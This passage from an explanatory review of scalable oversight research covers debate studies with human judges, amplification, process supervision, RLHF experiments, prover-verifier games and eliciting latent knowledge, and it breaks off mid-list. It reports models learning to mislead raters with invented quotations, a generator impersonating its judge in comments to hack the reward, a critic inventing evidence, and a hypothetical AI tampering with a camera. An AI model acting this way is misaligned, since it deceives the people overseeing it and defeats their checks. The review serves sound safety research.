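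Even in the 72 sessions without manipulation, judges identified the culprit only about 51% of the time. The innocent suspect in each debate was the one readers of the original story had been most inclined to think guilty, and the evidence allowed competing interpretations. In the experiments with hidden science-fiction stories, a quotation could often settle the question, but here judges had to decide what agreed facts implied, which is closer to judging someone else's reasoning. The judges in the earlier experiments also had training or practice, so the type of question may not explain the whole difference.

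Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards the first speaker. But there were only four stories, and the speaking order was the same in every debate about a given story, so the truthful side may have spoken first in debates about the two easier stories.

People who noticed the rhetoric were less likely to be swayed by it, but they were no better at finding the culprit. Of the 297 people who read a manipulated debate, 88 correctly named the side using the rhetoric. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. People reported biased arguing almost as often when there was no manipulation (49%) as when there was (55%). Experience with debates did not help people resist the rhetoric, and people very familiar with detective stories did worse than those who knew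 little about them.

Judges who based their verdict on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Liu and colleagues propose directing judges' attention to such evidence. This might have worked well in a story about a stolen necklace, where 29 of the 34 people who relied on physical clues, such as heel marks in a carpet, found the culprit, and only four of the other 16 did. But in a story about a missing quarterback, people who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the others, so a judge would need to know in advance which kind of case they were facing.

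### Do confident judges deserve more trust?

The results of the two October 2026 studies differ on whether more confident judges were more accurate. In Carro and colleagues' pooled data, judges were right 61.3% of the time overall and 75.0% when their confidence was at least 85 out of 100. In Liu and colleagues' data, confidence did not predict accuracy, and people who chose one of the top two ratings on a seven-point confidence scale were right less than half the time.

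The type of question may explain this. People judging a claim about fusion or aircraft can compare the arguments with what they already know, which makes them both more confident and more often right. When the question is about an invented crime, judges know only what the debaters choose to mention, so their confidence may mostly reflect how well one side told its story. The way the debates were chosen may also contribute, since Carro and colleagues did not select theirs to be misleading. Neither study tested these explanations.

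Even where confidence is informative, people overstate it. Judges in Michael and colleagues' human debates were right 88% of the time when they said they were at least 95% sure, and Rahman and colleagues found the most overconfidence in ratings above 80%. This matters for juries because confidence-weighted voting gave Carro and colleagues their best result. In the detective debates, each extra point of confidence raised the odds that a judge had sided with the manipulated argument by 19%, though this effect was barely statistically significant. If that pattern is real, weighting votes by confidence would give more influence to people the rhetoric had persuaded.

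## Splitting a question into parts that people can judge

Decomposition gives each person something smaller to judge than a whole debate. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) uses the example of choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. Few people could tell at a glance which design is better, and it would take about ten years to see how one performs. But a person could ask separately how useful each design would be, what it would cost and what might go wrong. The question about cost splits into construction, maintenance and disruption, and construction splits into finding comparable projects and working out how this one differs. The splitting continues until it reaches questions that someone can answer or check. Combining the answers takes value judgments, such as how much risk to accept.

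### Amplification

Answering every hard question this way would take an enormous amount of human work. Amplification uses a small amount of that work to train a model, in four steps:

1. A person receives a question, gives a subquestion to a copy of the current model and reads its answer. After doing this a fixed number of times, the person writes a final answer.
2. A second model learns to imitate the person's subquestions and final answers.
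3. The imitator takes the person's place and answers many more questions with copies of the first model.
4. The first model learns to give the team's answers directly, without helpers.

The steps run in parallel and repeat. At first the model's answers are useless, so the person can answer only the questions that need no help, and the model learns to answer those. The person can then delegate them to the model, which lets the two together answer slightly harder questions, and the model learns those too. Suppose the person splits every question into three subquestions and the model imitates perfectly. After one round, an answer from the model replaces one piece of human work. After two rounds it replaces four pieces, one by the person and three by helpers, and after ten rounds it replaces 29,524.

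The loop has no answer key, so the only standard of correctness is how the person splits questions and combines answers. The method therefore depends on two assumptions.

The first assumption is that hard questions split into parts that people can judge. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes reducing any question that is too hard to supervise to ones "that we hypothesize can be supervised". Christiano and colleagues argue that the assumption requires little, because a team of ten copies of a model only has to do slightly better than one copy, and the model can learn from each small gain. They add that human organisations often outperform individuals despite internal politics, which copies of a model would not have. But employees can spend years getting to know a project, whereas the person in amplification may see only short questions and answers.

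The second assumption is that errors do not build up. If an answer depends on 100 steps and people judge each one correctly 99% of the time, all 100 judgments are correct only 37% of the time. The table applies the same 99% accuracy to the example with three subquestions.

| Round | Pieces of work behind one answer | Chance that all are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99% |
| 2 | 4 | 96% |
| 3 | 13 | 88% |
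| 4 | 40 | 67% |
| 5 | 121 | 30% |

These figures assume that mistakes are independent and that a single mistake spoils the answer, but a person may notice that a subanswer looks odd and ask again. Redundancy also helps. If three people judged each of the 100 steps and made independent errors, the majority would be right on all 100 steps 97% of the time. But the helpers in amplification are copies of one model and probably make many of the same mistakes, so a vote among them would correct much less. The figures also don't cover obfuscated arguments, in which a false step is hard to find even for someone who knows it exists.

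Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five small computing tasks, such as finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points. The model learned the tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, so errors did not build up enough to ruin the training. The model needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, whereas learning from correct answers took tens of millions. But a hand-written program split the questions without mistakes, so the tests provide no evidence about whether people can split real questions.

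*Recursive reward modelling* applies the same idea to evaluating work. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposes that people first train a simple assistant by rating its outputs. The assistant then helps them rate a more capable system, which can help them rate the next one. To judge an AI-written fantasy novel, for example, a person could use assistants that summarise the plot, follow the development of each character and check the grammar. These assistants need to cover every aspect that matters. If nobody evaluates the pacing, training may push it in any direction. The proposal left open whether an assistant's small mistakes would lead to larger ones in the next system. In October 2025, Jain and colleagues still listed amplification and recursive reward modelling among methods that researchers had not evaluated on realistic tasks.

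### Judges who see one step each

Researchers have tested some parts of the idea with people. The research organisation Ought (2020) asked whether people who each see one step of an argument can together judge the whole. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then built a case for the claim from subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Some judges saw only a subclaim and its quotations. Others saw the main claim and had to assume all the subclaims were true. At least four people rated each step, and the claim passed only if every step did.

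Of the 49 claims in the analysis, 25 were false, so rejecting everything would have been right on 51%. At the best setting, the combined verdicts were right on 69%. The method then caught 24 of the 25 false claims but also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. The fallible organiser checking a schedule faced the same trade-off.

Even the 69% is optimistic, because Ought chose the rules for combining ratings after seeing the results. Three other settings gave 67%, 59% and 55%. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, so the result depended heavily on whether the rule used the middle rating or one of the lowest.

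The mistakes show why even a small step can be hard to judge. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. Its subclaims were that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. Judges accepted that the claim followed from these subclaims, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could not point out that evidence was missing, because experts could reply only with quotations. Such missing evidence contributed to eight of the nine false claims that passed at one of the settings.

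### Summaries of summaries

OpenAI used decomposition to train a model to summarise novels, a task that is slow for people to judge. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) had versions of GPT-3 summarise short sections of a novel, then groups of those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. At each level, people wrote example summaries or chose the better of two, and the model learned from these examples and choices. Nobody had to read a whole book to give this feedback. Collecting the same kind of data from people who had read the books would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

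For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries on a seven-point scale. More than 5% of the best model's summaries received a six and more than 15% received a five, scores that human summaries sometimes received too. On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones, and many read like lists of events.

Errors built up in this experiment. Ratings for whole-book summaries were significantly lower than those for any of the separate summarising tasks. People at the higher levels compared a summary only with the summaries beneath it, not with the book, so a mistake lower down became part of the text that the next summary had to match. Training on all levels also worked no better than training on only the first group of sections and their combined summary.

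The experiment addressed only length, one of the obstacles that make outputs hard to judge. Anyone who judged the parts could have judged the whole after reading the book. A fixed program divided the text, so the experiment also did not test whether people can find a good way to split an unfamiliar problem.

### Marking each step of a solution

Mathematical solutions already come in steps. In *process supervision*, people mark each step as right or wrong, and a reward model learns to predict their marks. In *outcome supervision*, the reward model learns only from whether the final answer was right. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues collected about 800,000 marks on the steps of 75,000 solutions written by a version of GPT-4. Their reward model estimated the probability that each step of a new solution was correct, then multiplied these probabilities to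 score the solution. A solution with 100 steps at 99% each would score 37%.

The researchers had GPT-4 write many solutions to each problem and let the reward model choose one. With process supervision, the chosen solution was right on 78.2% of 500 problems from MATH, then a difficult benchmark. On 234 questions from recent examinations, process supervision scored 72.9%, outcome supervision 63.8%, and taking the most common final answer 61.3%. Marks on steps contain more information than marks on final answers alone, because they locate the first error and can expose bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

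The people who marked the steps could see the correct final answer. To take part, they also had to agree with the researchers' marks at least 75% of the time on a set of test questions. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn a lot from good judgments of steps, but it did not measure how well people make those judgments when nobody knows the answer.

Later work on process supervision has largely replaced the human judges. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes human marking as costly and difficult to scale, and explains a common alternative. A model continues the solution many times from a given step, and the step's mark is the share of continuations that reach the correct answer. This requires an answer key or an automatic test, which people judging work beyond their competence lack. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) compares this method, using eight continuations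 per step, with marks derived from the internal workings of an AI model. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that reward models trained on steps typically failed to generalise to mathematics harder than the standard benchmarks.

AI judges can also be more accurate when a question is split into parts. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) splits the question of whether a coding agent did its job into three, which cover the task's requirements, the format of the output and signs of errors in the logs. Each one alone gave 75.2% to 76.4% accuracy, and averaging all three gave 78.3%.

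### When the model fills in most of the parts

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) is the closest recent successor with human judges, and its result was less encouraging. Shi, Christ and colleagues collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, including factual questions, plans by AI agents and possible cases of deception. In one condition, Gemini split each item into subtasks and filled in the answers it was confident about. The person could edit those answers and had to supply the rest.

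Groups of three were right on 62.5% of the items without help and 64.5% with the subtasks. The subtasks raised their accuracy by 11.5 percentage points where Gemini's own answer was right, but lowered it from 36.2% to 21.8% where Gemini was wrong. Out of every 100 items, the groups corrected about 13 of Gemini's errors without help and about eight with the subtasks. They also recognised 89.7% of unsafe plans without help and 84.9% with the subtasks.

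On a set of questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it had left nothing blank. People were therefore mostly reviewing Gemini's answers, which risks the over-reliance that Jain and colleagues found when they showed people an AI rater's verdicts. Leaving more of the subtasks to people might work better. Shi and colleagues warn that the comparison between conditions is observational, so the subtasks may not have caused the whole difference.

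Asking people to make small choices may be more useful before the work begins. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, built a system that helps people without technical training say what they want from a website. It divides the design into topics and asks the user to choose or rank options or answer "don't know". With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the resulting plans met 55.4% of the intended requirements, compared with 35.9% after an ordinary conversation and 46.4% with no conversation. An AI model played the user in most of the tests. Stating the requirements clearly is also only part of judging an output, because someone must still check whether the finished program meets them.

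### Experts who can only rule answers out

Some questions cross so many fields that no single expert can answer them, but each may still be able to reject an answer. A cardiologist, for example, might rule out heart disease without knowing what illness the patient has. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, accepted at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show how to estimate a model's accuracy from such rejections. They call this kind of feedback *partitioned human supervision*.

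Each question has K options, one of which is correct, and each option belongs to one specialist's field. The researchers pick a specialist at random and ask whether the option in that specialist's field is correct. A "yes" identifies the correct answer, and a "no" rules out one option. Because the specialist is picked at random, every wrong option is equally likely to be the one ruled out.

Let A be the model's accuracy and r the rate at which the model's answer turns out to be the ruled-out option. This can happen only when the model is wrong, which has probability 1 − A. A wrong model has chosen one of the K − 1 wrong options, and the chance that the specialist ruled out that particular one is 1/(K − 1). So

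r = (1 − A)/(K − 1), which gives A = 1 − (K − 1)r.

If the model picks the ruled-out option 10% of the time on questions with four options, its accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.1, or 70%. Yin and colleagues write accuracy as A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2), where K is the number of options and q is the rate at which the model avoids the ruled-out option. With K = 4 and q = 0.9, this gives 2.7 − 2, or 70%.

A rejection carries less information than a correct answer, so matching the precision of n questions with known answers takes n × (1 + (K − 2)/A) rejections. For the model in the example, it takes about 386 rejections to match 100 known answers. With 16 options and an accuracy of 20%, it takes 7,100. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with up to ten options per question, 300 rejections gave an average estimate of 77.0%, close to the 78.0% from the full answer key. But the typical error of a single estimate was about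 eight percentage points, compared with 2.4 for 300 ordinary answers.

The researchers generated the rejections in these tests from answer keys, not from specialists, so every rejection was correct. Real experts would make mistakes, and the formula magnifies their effect. Suppose one rejection in 20 wrongly rules out the correct option, and these mistakes are unrelated to the model's own. The model in the example would then give a ruled-out answer 13% of the time, and the estimate would drop from 70% to 61%. Fields can also overlap. For an illness that involves both the heart and the kidneys, there may be no single specialist who can say yes or no.

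The method estimates how often a model is right across many questions, but a patient who wants to know whether one diagnosis is correct learns little from ruling out one other disease. With four options, ruling out one incorrect option at random leaves a wrong answer undetected two times out of three.

### When the difficulty is in how the parts fit

A detail can look unimportant until the reader knows the ending, as in a mystery novel. Wu and colleagues' model also misinterpreted a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* in which someone asks for a character's hand. The chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model was given only a short section, and its summary described a marriage proposal. Someone judging the summary against that section alone could easily have accepted it.

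Splitting the book more flexibly could fix some of these errors. Someone who knows how the mystery ends could ask whether an earlier chapter contains a clue. Amplification allows such follow-up questions, but the book experiment used a fixed division. Wu and colleagues doubt that follow-up questions would solve everything. Resentment between two characters may build through dozens of small remarks, none important enough for a chapter summary. Readers of single chapters could look for these remarks if asked, but someone may need to understand the whole book to think of asking.

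The same difficulty affects arguments built from many pieces of evidence. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, imagine ten research papers that each suggest a new AI system is safe and each have a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if they all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and that theory has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong could be about one in 20. Even if ten judges each assessed one paper perfectly, including its 20% uncertainty, whoever combined their verdicts could still be far too confident. Comparing the papers in pairs may not reveal the problem, because a group of results can depend on one another even when no two of them do.

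Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing oversight methods have no satisfactory way to recombine such parts. Some parts are also hard to judge on their own, such as how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a large one. Bowkis and colleagues still consider splitting a question useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they say it is an open question how often this is true in AI safety research. One test they propose would give non-experts problems whose parts depend on each other in complicated ways, chosen so that experts can score the combined verdict.

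## Training a model on a weaker judge's verdicts

In most of the experiments with human judges, the verdicts had no effect on the AI system that produced the answers. RLHF and similar methods use the verdicts to train the system, which makes the judge's job harder. Suppose a model cannot solve a certain problem and produces 100 different wrong answers, of which the judge rejects 99. A test on these answers would put the judge's accuracy at 99%. But training rewards only the one answer the judge accepted, so the model learns to give answers like it. The judge could then be wrong about nearly everything the model writes on such problems, without having become any worse at judging. Training in effect searches for the judge's errors, and we cannot tell from a test on a fixed model how many it will find.

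### Raters misled after RLHF

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in people. They trained small open models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program to solve a given problem.

The rewards came from automatic substitutes for human raters. For the reading task, one reward model was trained on the general preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare replies from two models. Another was trained on people's ratings of arguments about passages like those in the task. For the programming task, a program received a reward if it passed the two simplest tests available, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own.

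People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. The 35 freelancers had three minutes for each answer to a reading question, and the ten students had ten minutes for each program. Training changed their verdicts but barely changed how often the outputs were correct.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
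|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific ratings | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so less effort by the raters does not explain the change. The trained reading model invented more believable quotations and statistics. It also argued consistently for one answer, whereas the earlier version sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code with fewer helper functions, so raters had to rely on tests. Its faulty programs could pass all three to five tests that a rater wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded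 the models for true correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, doubt that ordinary RLHF would have done this. They accept that training on feedback can teach a model to mislead, and say it has happened in products trained on users' reactions. But they found in the experiment's code that the reading model received only the beginning of each passage during training. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened examples lacked the information needed to find the answer. The reward models received none of the passage. The reading model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models could not have identified a correct answer, so the main thing training could improve was persuasive wording.

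Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with general preferences, using a newer model that read the full passages and wrote out its reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text explains why the model learned so little, but the original drop in accuracy must also have depended on the older model or the lack of written reasoning.

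This replication covered one of the three settings and used no human judges. Chandna and colleagues also found that roughly a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task were cut off, and that a tight length limit may have encouraged dense code. They did not repeat the training for this task. The programming result is probably the more reliable one, since most descriptions were complete and raters could run the code.

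Wen and colleagues told their critics that they limited the information deliberately, because human raters cannot check long texts either. Withholding the text would clearly be a mistake for a company training a reading assistant, but it is a fair, if extreme, comparison for judgment beyond one's competence, because a judge who cannot check an answer can reward only how it sounds. However, the reading model also lacked the facts, and a more capable model that could find the right answer might have done better by giving it.

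### Training for solutions that are easy to check

Training can also make outputs easier to judge, as reported in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The researchers first trained an OpenAI model on school mathematics, rewarding only correct final answers. Accuracy rose, but the model started solving each problem several times, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI, contractors given 45 seconds per solution made nearly twice as many errors judging solutions from the heavily trained model as judging those from less trained versions.

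The alternative was a game between a large model, the prover, and a small one, the verifier. Each round had three steps:

1. The verifier learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
2. The prover received an instruction to be either helpful or sneaky. A helpful prover earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly, and a sneaky one for incorrect solutions that the verifier scored highly.
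3. Solutions from both roles joined the verifier's training data for the next round.

Over the rounds, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the model's solutions before training, and more often correct. They were still less often correct than solutions from a model trained for correctness alone, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. This may be because the model had to use the same text to work out the answer and to present it. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposes training one model to solve problems and a second, the translator, to rewrite its solutions in a form that is easy to check.

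The game worked when the verifier was smaller than the prover, with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of its training compute. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it stopped getting harder to fool and the solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very small verifier cannot check the work and that a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself, but poorly chosen training settings could also explain both failures.

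The contractors took no part in the training, so the model's habit of writing clearly for a small model carried over to people. But the contractors were short of time, and they probably had the knowledge they needed, since the problems came from school mathematics. The method also requires the correct answer to every training problem. Kirchner and colleagues hope that the clear writing will extend to problems without known answers, but they did not test this.

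In a variant of the game, the prover had no assigned role and was rewarded just for convincing the verifier, which was retrained on the results. The verifier generally became harder to fool, but the contractors' accuracy did not measurably change. Although this comparison comes from a pilot study with design flaws, it suggests that training a better model judge does not necessarily help human judges.

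### AI models as stand-in judges

Experiments on training need far more verdicts than people can give. Even without any training, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used about five million model calls to compare protocols on nine tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and the judge was either the same model or one of three weaker ones.

Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every kind of task. When the debaters could read a text that the judges could not, all judges but the weakest were also more accurate with debate than when answering alone. On mathematics, logic and science questions, where the judges had the same information as the debaters, debate gave judges weaker than the debaters little or no advantage over answering alone. Stronger debaters led to slightly more accurate verdicts, but the trend was weaker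 than the one Khan and colleagues had found.

In open consultancy, where the consultant argues for the answer it prefers, judges were about equally likely to believe the consultant whether it was right or wrong. This result matters most for training, because training on those verdicts would not correct the consultant's mistakes. When an opponent argued against the first debater, judges were slightly less accurate than in consultancy if that debater had chosen the right answer, but much better at noticing if it had chosen the wrong one.

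*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied when a critic helps. A stronger model wrote a program or solved a visual logic puzzle and defended its answer. Another copy of that model, acting as the critic, then chose whether to agree. The table shows how adding the critic to open consultancy changed the judge's score. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. The last column shows how often a judge that reached the right verdict had checked the answer for itself.

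| Stronger model and its judge | Task | Change in score | Judge checked for itself, without → with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

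In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the criticism as a claim to check. The other two critics were no better than their judges at this, and those judges often just summarised the criticism. Most of the benefit came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. Accepting a wrong answer is the error that does the most damage in training. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing.

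Five pairs is a small sample, and the first gain shrank from 14.0 points to 7.3 when the judge was given a simpler prompt. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June 2026 update by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, added mathematics problems and described the condition as a minimum level of capability in the judge. That minimum cannot be a fixed success rate on the task, because Gemini 3 Flash benefited although it solved only 12.5% of the puzzles alone, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59.0% of the programming problems and did not benefit.

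Engels and colleagues studied the limits of oversight protocols in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). They compared debate with three other contests between an overseer and the system it oversees: a game of Mafia, a search for malicious code and a war game. They measured the gap in strength between the two sides in Elo points, the scale used to rate chess players. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary of the results, debate had the highest success rate of the four at a given gap, but all four rates fell as the overseen system grew stronger.

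### Training against a frozen judge

None of these comparisons trained a model on the verdicts. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) made an early attempt to do so in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, and found that judges became more accurate as debaters learned to win. The debaters argued about reading-comprehension questions and had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

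In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested debate where the model produces its own answers. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge replaces human raters. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model both to solve competition mathematics problems, as the generator, and to argue against solutions, as the critic. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was not trained. It could solve about 67% of the problems itself, slightly more than the generator could at the start of training, but the generator soon overtook it.

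The judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The generator's reward was the share of votes in its favour and the critic's was the rest, so six favourable votes gave the generator 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the true answers only for measurement.

Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The generator began inserting comments that impersonated the judge or a critic into its solutions. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained such comments, and by 60% nearly all did. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

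With the critic, accuracy peaked higher and stayed near its peak. On problems kept out of training, it peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the reward came from the true answers. The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training without it and training on the true answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two extra points, because developers without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

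The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones fell steadily without the critic and held up for much longer with it. Unlike plain accuracy, this correlation stays near zero for a judge that accepts nearly everything.

The evidence has some weak points. The figures combine four training runs with a critic and three without, and only one run used the true answers. The statistics treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Debate training also used a learning rate four times lower and spent only half of each batch on solutions, so slower learning may explain some of the delay in reward hacking.

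In early trials without a length limit, the critic's criticisms grew longer and it won almost every time, because the judge tended to favour long texts. The researchers then penalised criticisms longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. They think a critic will hack the judge unless some such rule restrains it, but 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle error.

Even with the limit, the critic did not become honest. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions but was rewarded for votes against the generator, and by the end of training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. It pointed out steps that the generator had skipped, but also quibbled over the wording of problems. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to 50 words, the critic routinely invented quotations and the judge often believed them. Letting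 the generator reply restored accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge. Rebuttals may therefore help in training, even though they added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' tests of fixed models.

In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained a critic using the true answers. It learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for its own verdict, but improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the right verdict. A critic can evidently detect an error without being able to show it to the judge. Part of the reason may be that the judge rules on the final answer, not the reasoning. A solution with a faulty step can still end in the right number, so a judge who accepts the criticism may still have to work out the answer without help.

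Two simpler remedies failed. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions led to faster reward hacking. Asking the generator for short numbered steps, which is supposed to make judging easier, also led to faster reward hacking and lowered peak accuracy.

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with a less encouraging result. As Kenton and colleagues describe it, the generator became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and reward hacking got worse. Wells and colleagues used easier problems that the generator had nearly mastered, so they held it back by limiting the length of its reasoning. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models.

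A generator can keep improving under a judge that has become unreliable. Suppose spurious objections lead the judge to reject 80% of correct solutions and 95% of incorrect ones. A correct solution is still four times as likely to be accepted as an incorrect one, so training favours correct solutions. But a person who relied on the judge's verdicts would discard four out of five correct solutions.

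### Learning past the supervisor's mistakes

*Weak-to-strong generalisation*, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a strong model on a weaker model's labels without correcting them first. Recchia and colleagues describe the question as whether the strong model can outperform its weaker supervisor. This is possible because the strong model already has much of the relevant knowledge from its earlier training. As with human raters, consistent mistakes do more harm than random ones, because the strong model can learn to reproduce them.

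A successor by Lang and colleagues (2025) adds a debate between strong models, and the weak supervisor trains on their arguments before it labels anything. Kenton and colleagues avoid training their judge this way because they want it to remain a fixed and trusted standard.

### From model judges to people

In these training experiments, the judge and the model it judges are usually closely related. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that theirs have similar designs and training data, and that the gap between a person and a far more capable system may produce different failures. A person would probably notice a fake comment from the judge in a solution. But people have other weaknesses, such as believing confident but empty rhetoric, and a search for outputs that fool a model judge would reveal these only where the model shares them.

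Results with model judges can also make a method look worse than it is. In Carro and colleagues' study, debate improved people's verdicts but not those of weaker AI models. Kenton and colleagues suspected in 2024 that their model judges were at a disadvantage because developers mostly train such models to answer questions directly, not to weigh two sides of an argument. They also said a key uncertainty was whether people will be able to follow superhuman systems' arguments.

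Developers may also use an older model to judge its successor, in which case the older model is the actual judge rather than a stand-in for a human. People would still have to find out whether the successor was exploiting the judge's errors.

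## Reading the model's internals instead of its answer

The critic in Kenton and colleagues' training experiment learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but had trouble convincing the judge. A model may therefore contain information about whether an answer is correct that its arguments don't convey to the judge. Researchers in *interpretability*, the study of how trained models work internally, have tried to read that information directly. If they could, the judge would not have to understand the answer.

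Even a perfect reading would only show what the model represents as true. If the model is wrong about a drug's side effects, the reading will be wrong too. The method is useful when the model's output differs from what it represents as true, for example because raters rewarded a persuasive falsehood or the training text repeats a popular misconception.

### The tampered camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault by operating machinery too complicated for the owner to follow. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera would show if the system took a proposed series of actions. The system then carries out the actions whose predicted video people would rate highest. But a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or tampers with the camera, can produce a video that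 looks just as good.

To predict that the camera will show a diamond after a theft, the predictor must represent the tampering. The owner only needs to know that tampering occurred, not how it works. Christiano and colleagues consider adding a *reporter*, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions. People would train it on simple situations where they can see everything that happens, and hope that it also answers correctly when they can't.

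Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's representation into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond among those points and reports whether it is inside the vault. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the video and reports that. The two give the same answers whenever people are right, so training on correct labels favors neither. After a successful theft with a tampered camera, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe. If people made mistakes in the training data, the simulator does better in training because it reproduces them.

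Training might still produce the translator, since the predictor already models what is going on and translating that may be the simplest way to answer. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible, but they want a method that works even in the worst case. Adding more cameras would not meet that standard either, because a more capable system might find a way to make all of them show a false picture.

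### How a truth probe works

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called *activations*, which change from layer to layer as the model processes the text. A *probe* is a small formula fitted to these numbers. The usual kind multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

p(x) = σ(θ·φ(x) + b)

Here φ(x) is the list of activations for the text x, θ is the probe's list of weights, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) keeps the result between 0 and 1. To build a truth probe, researchers can feed the model statements they know to be true or false and adjust the probe's weights until p is close to 1 for the true ones and 0 for the false ones. These weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe classifies a new statement by where its activations fall along that direction.

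This requires labels, which people cannot reliably supply for questions beyond their competence. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find the direction without labels. Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" cannot both be the right answer to a clear question. It has four steps:

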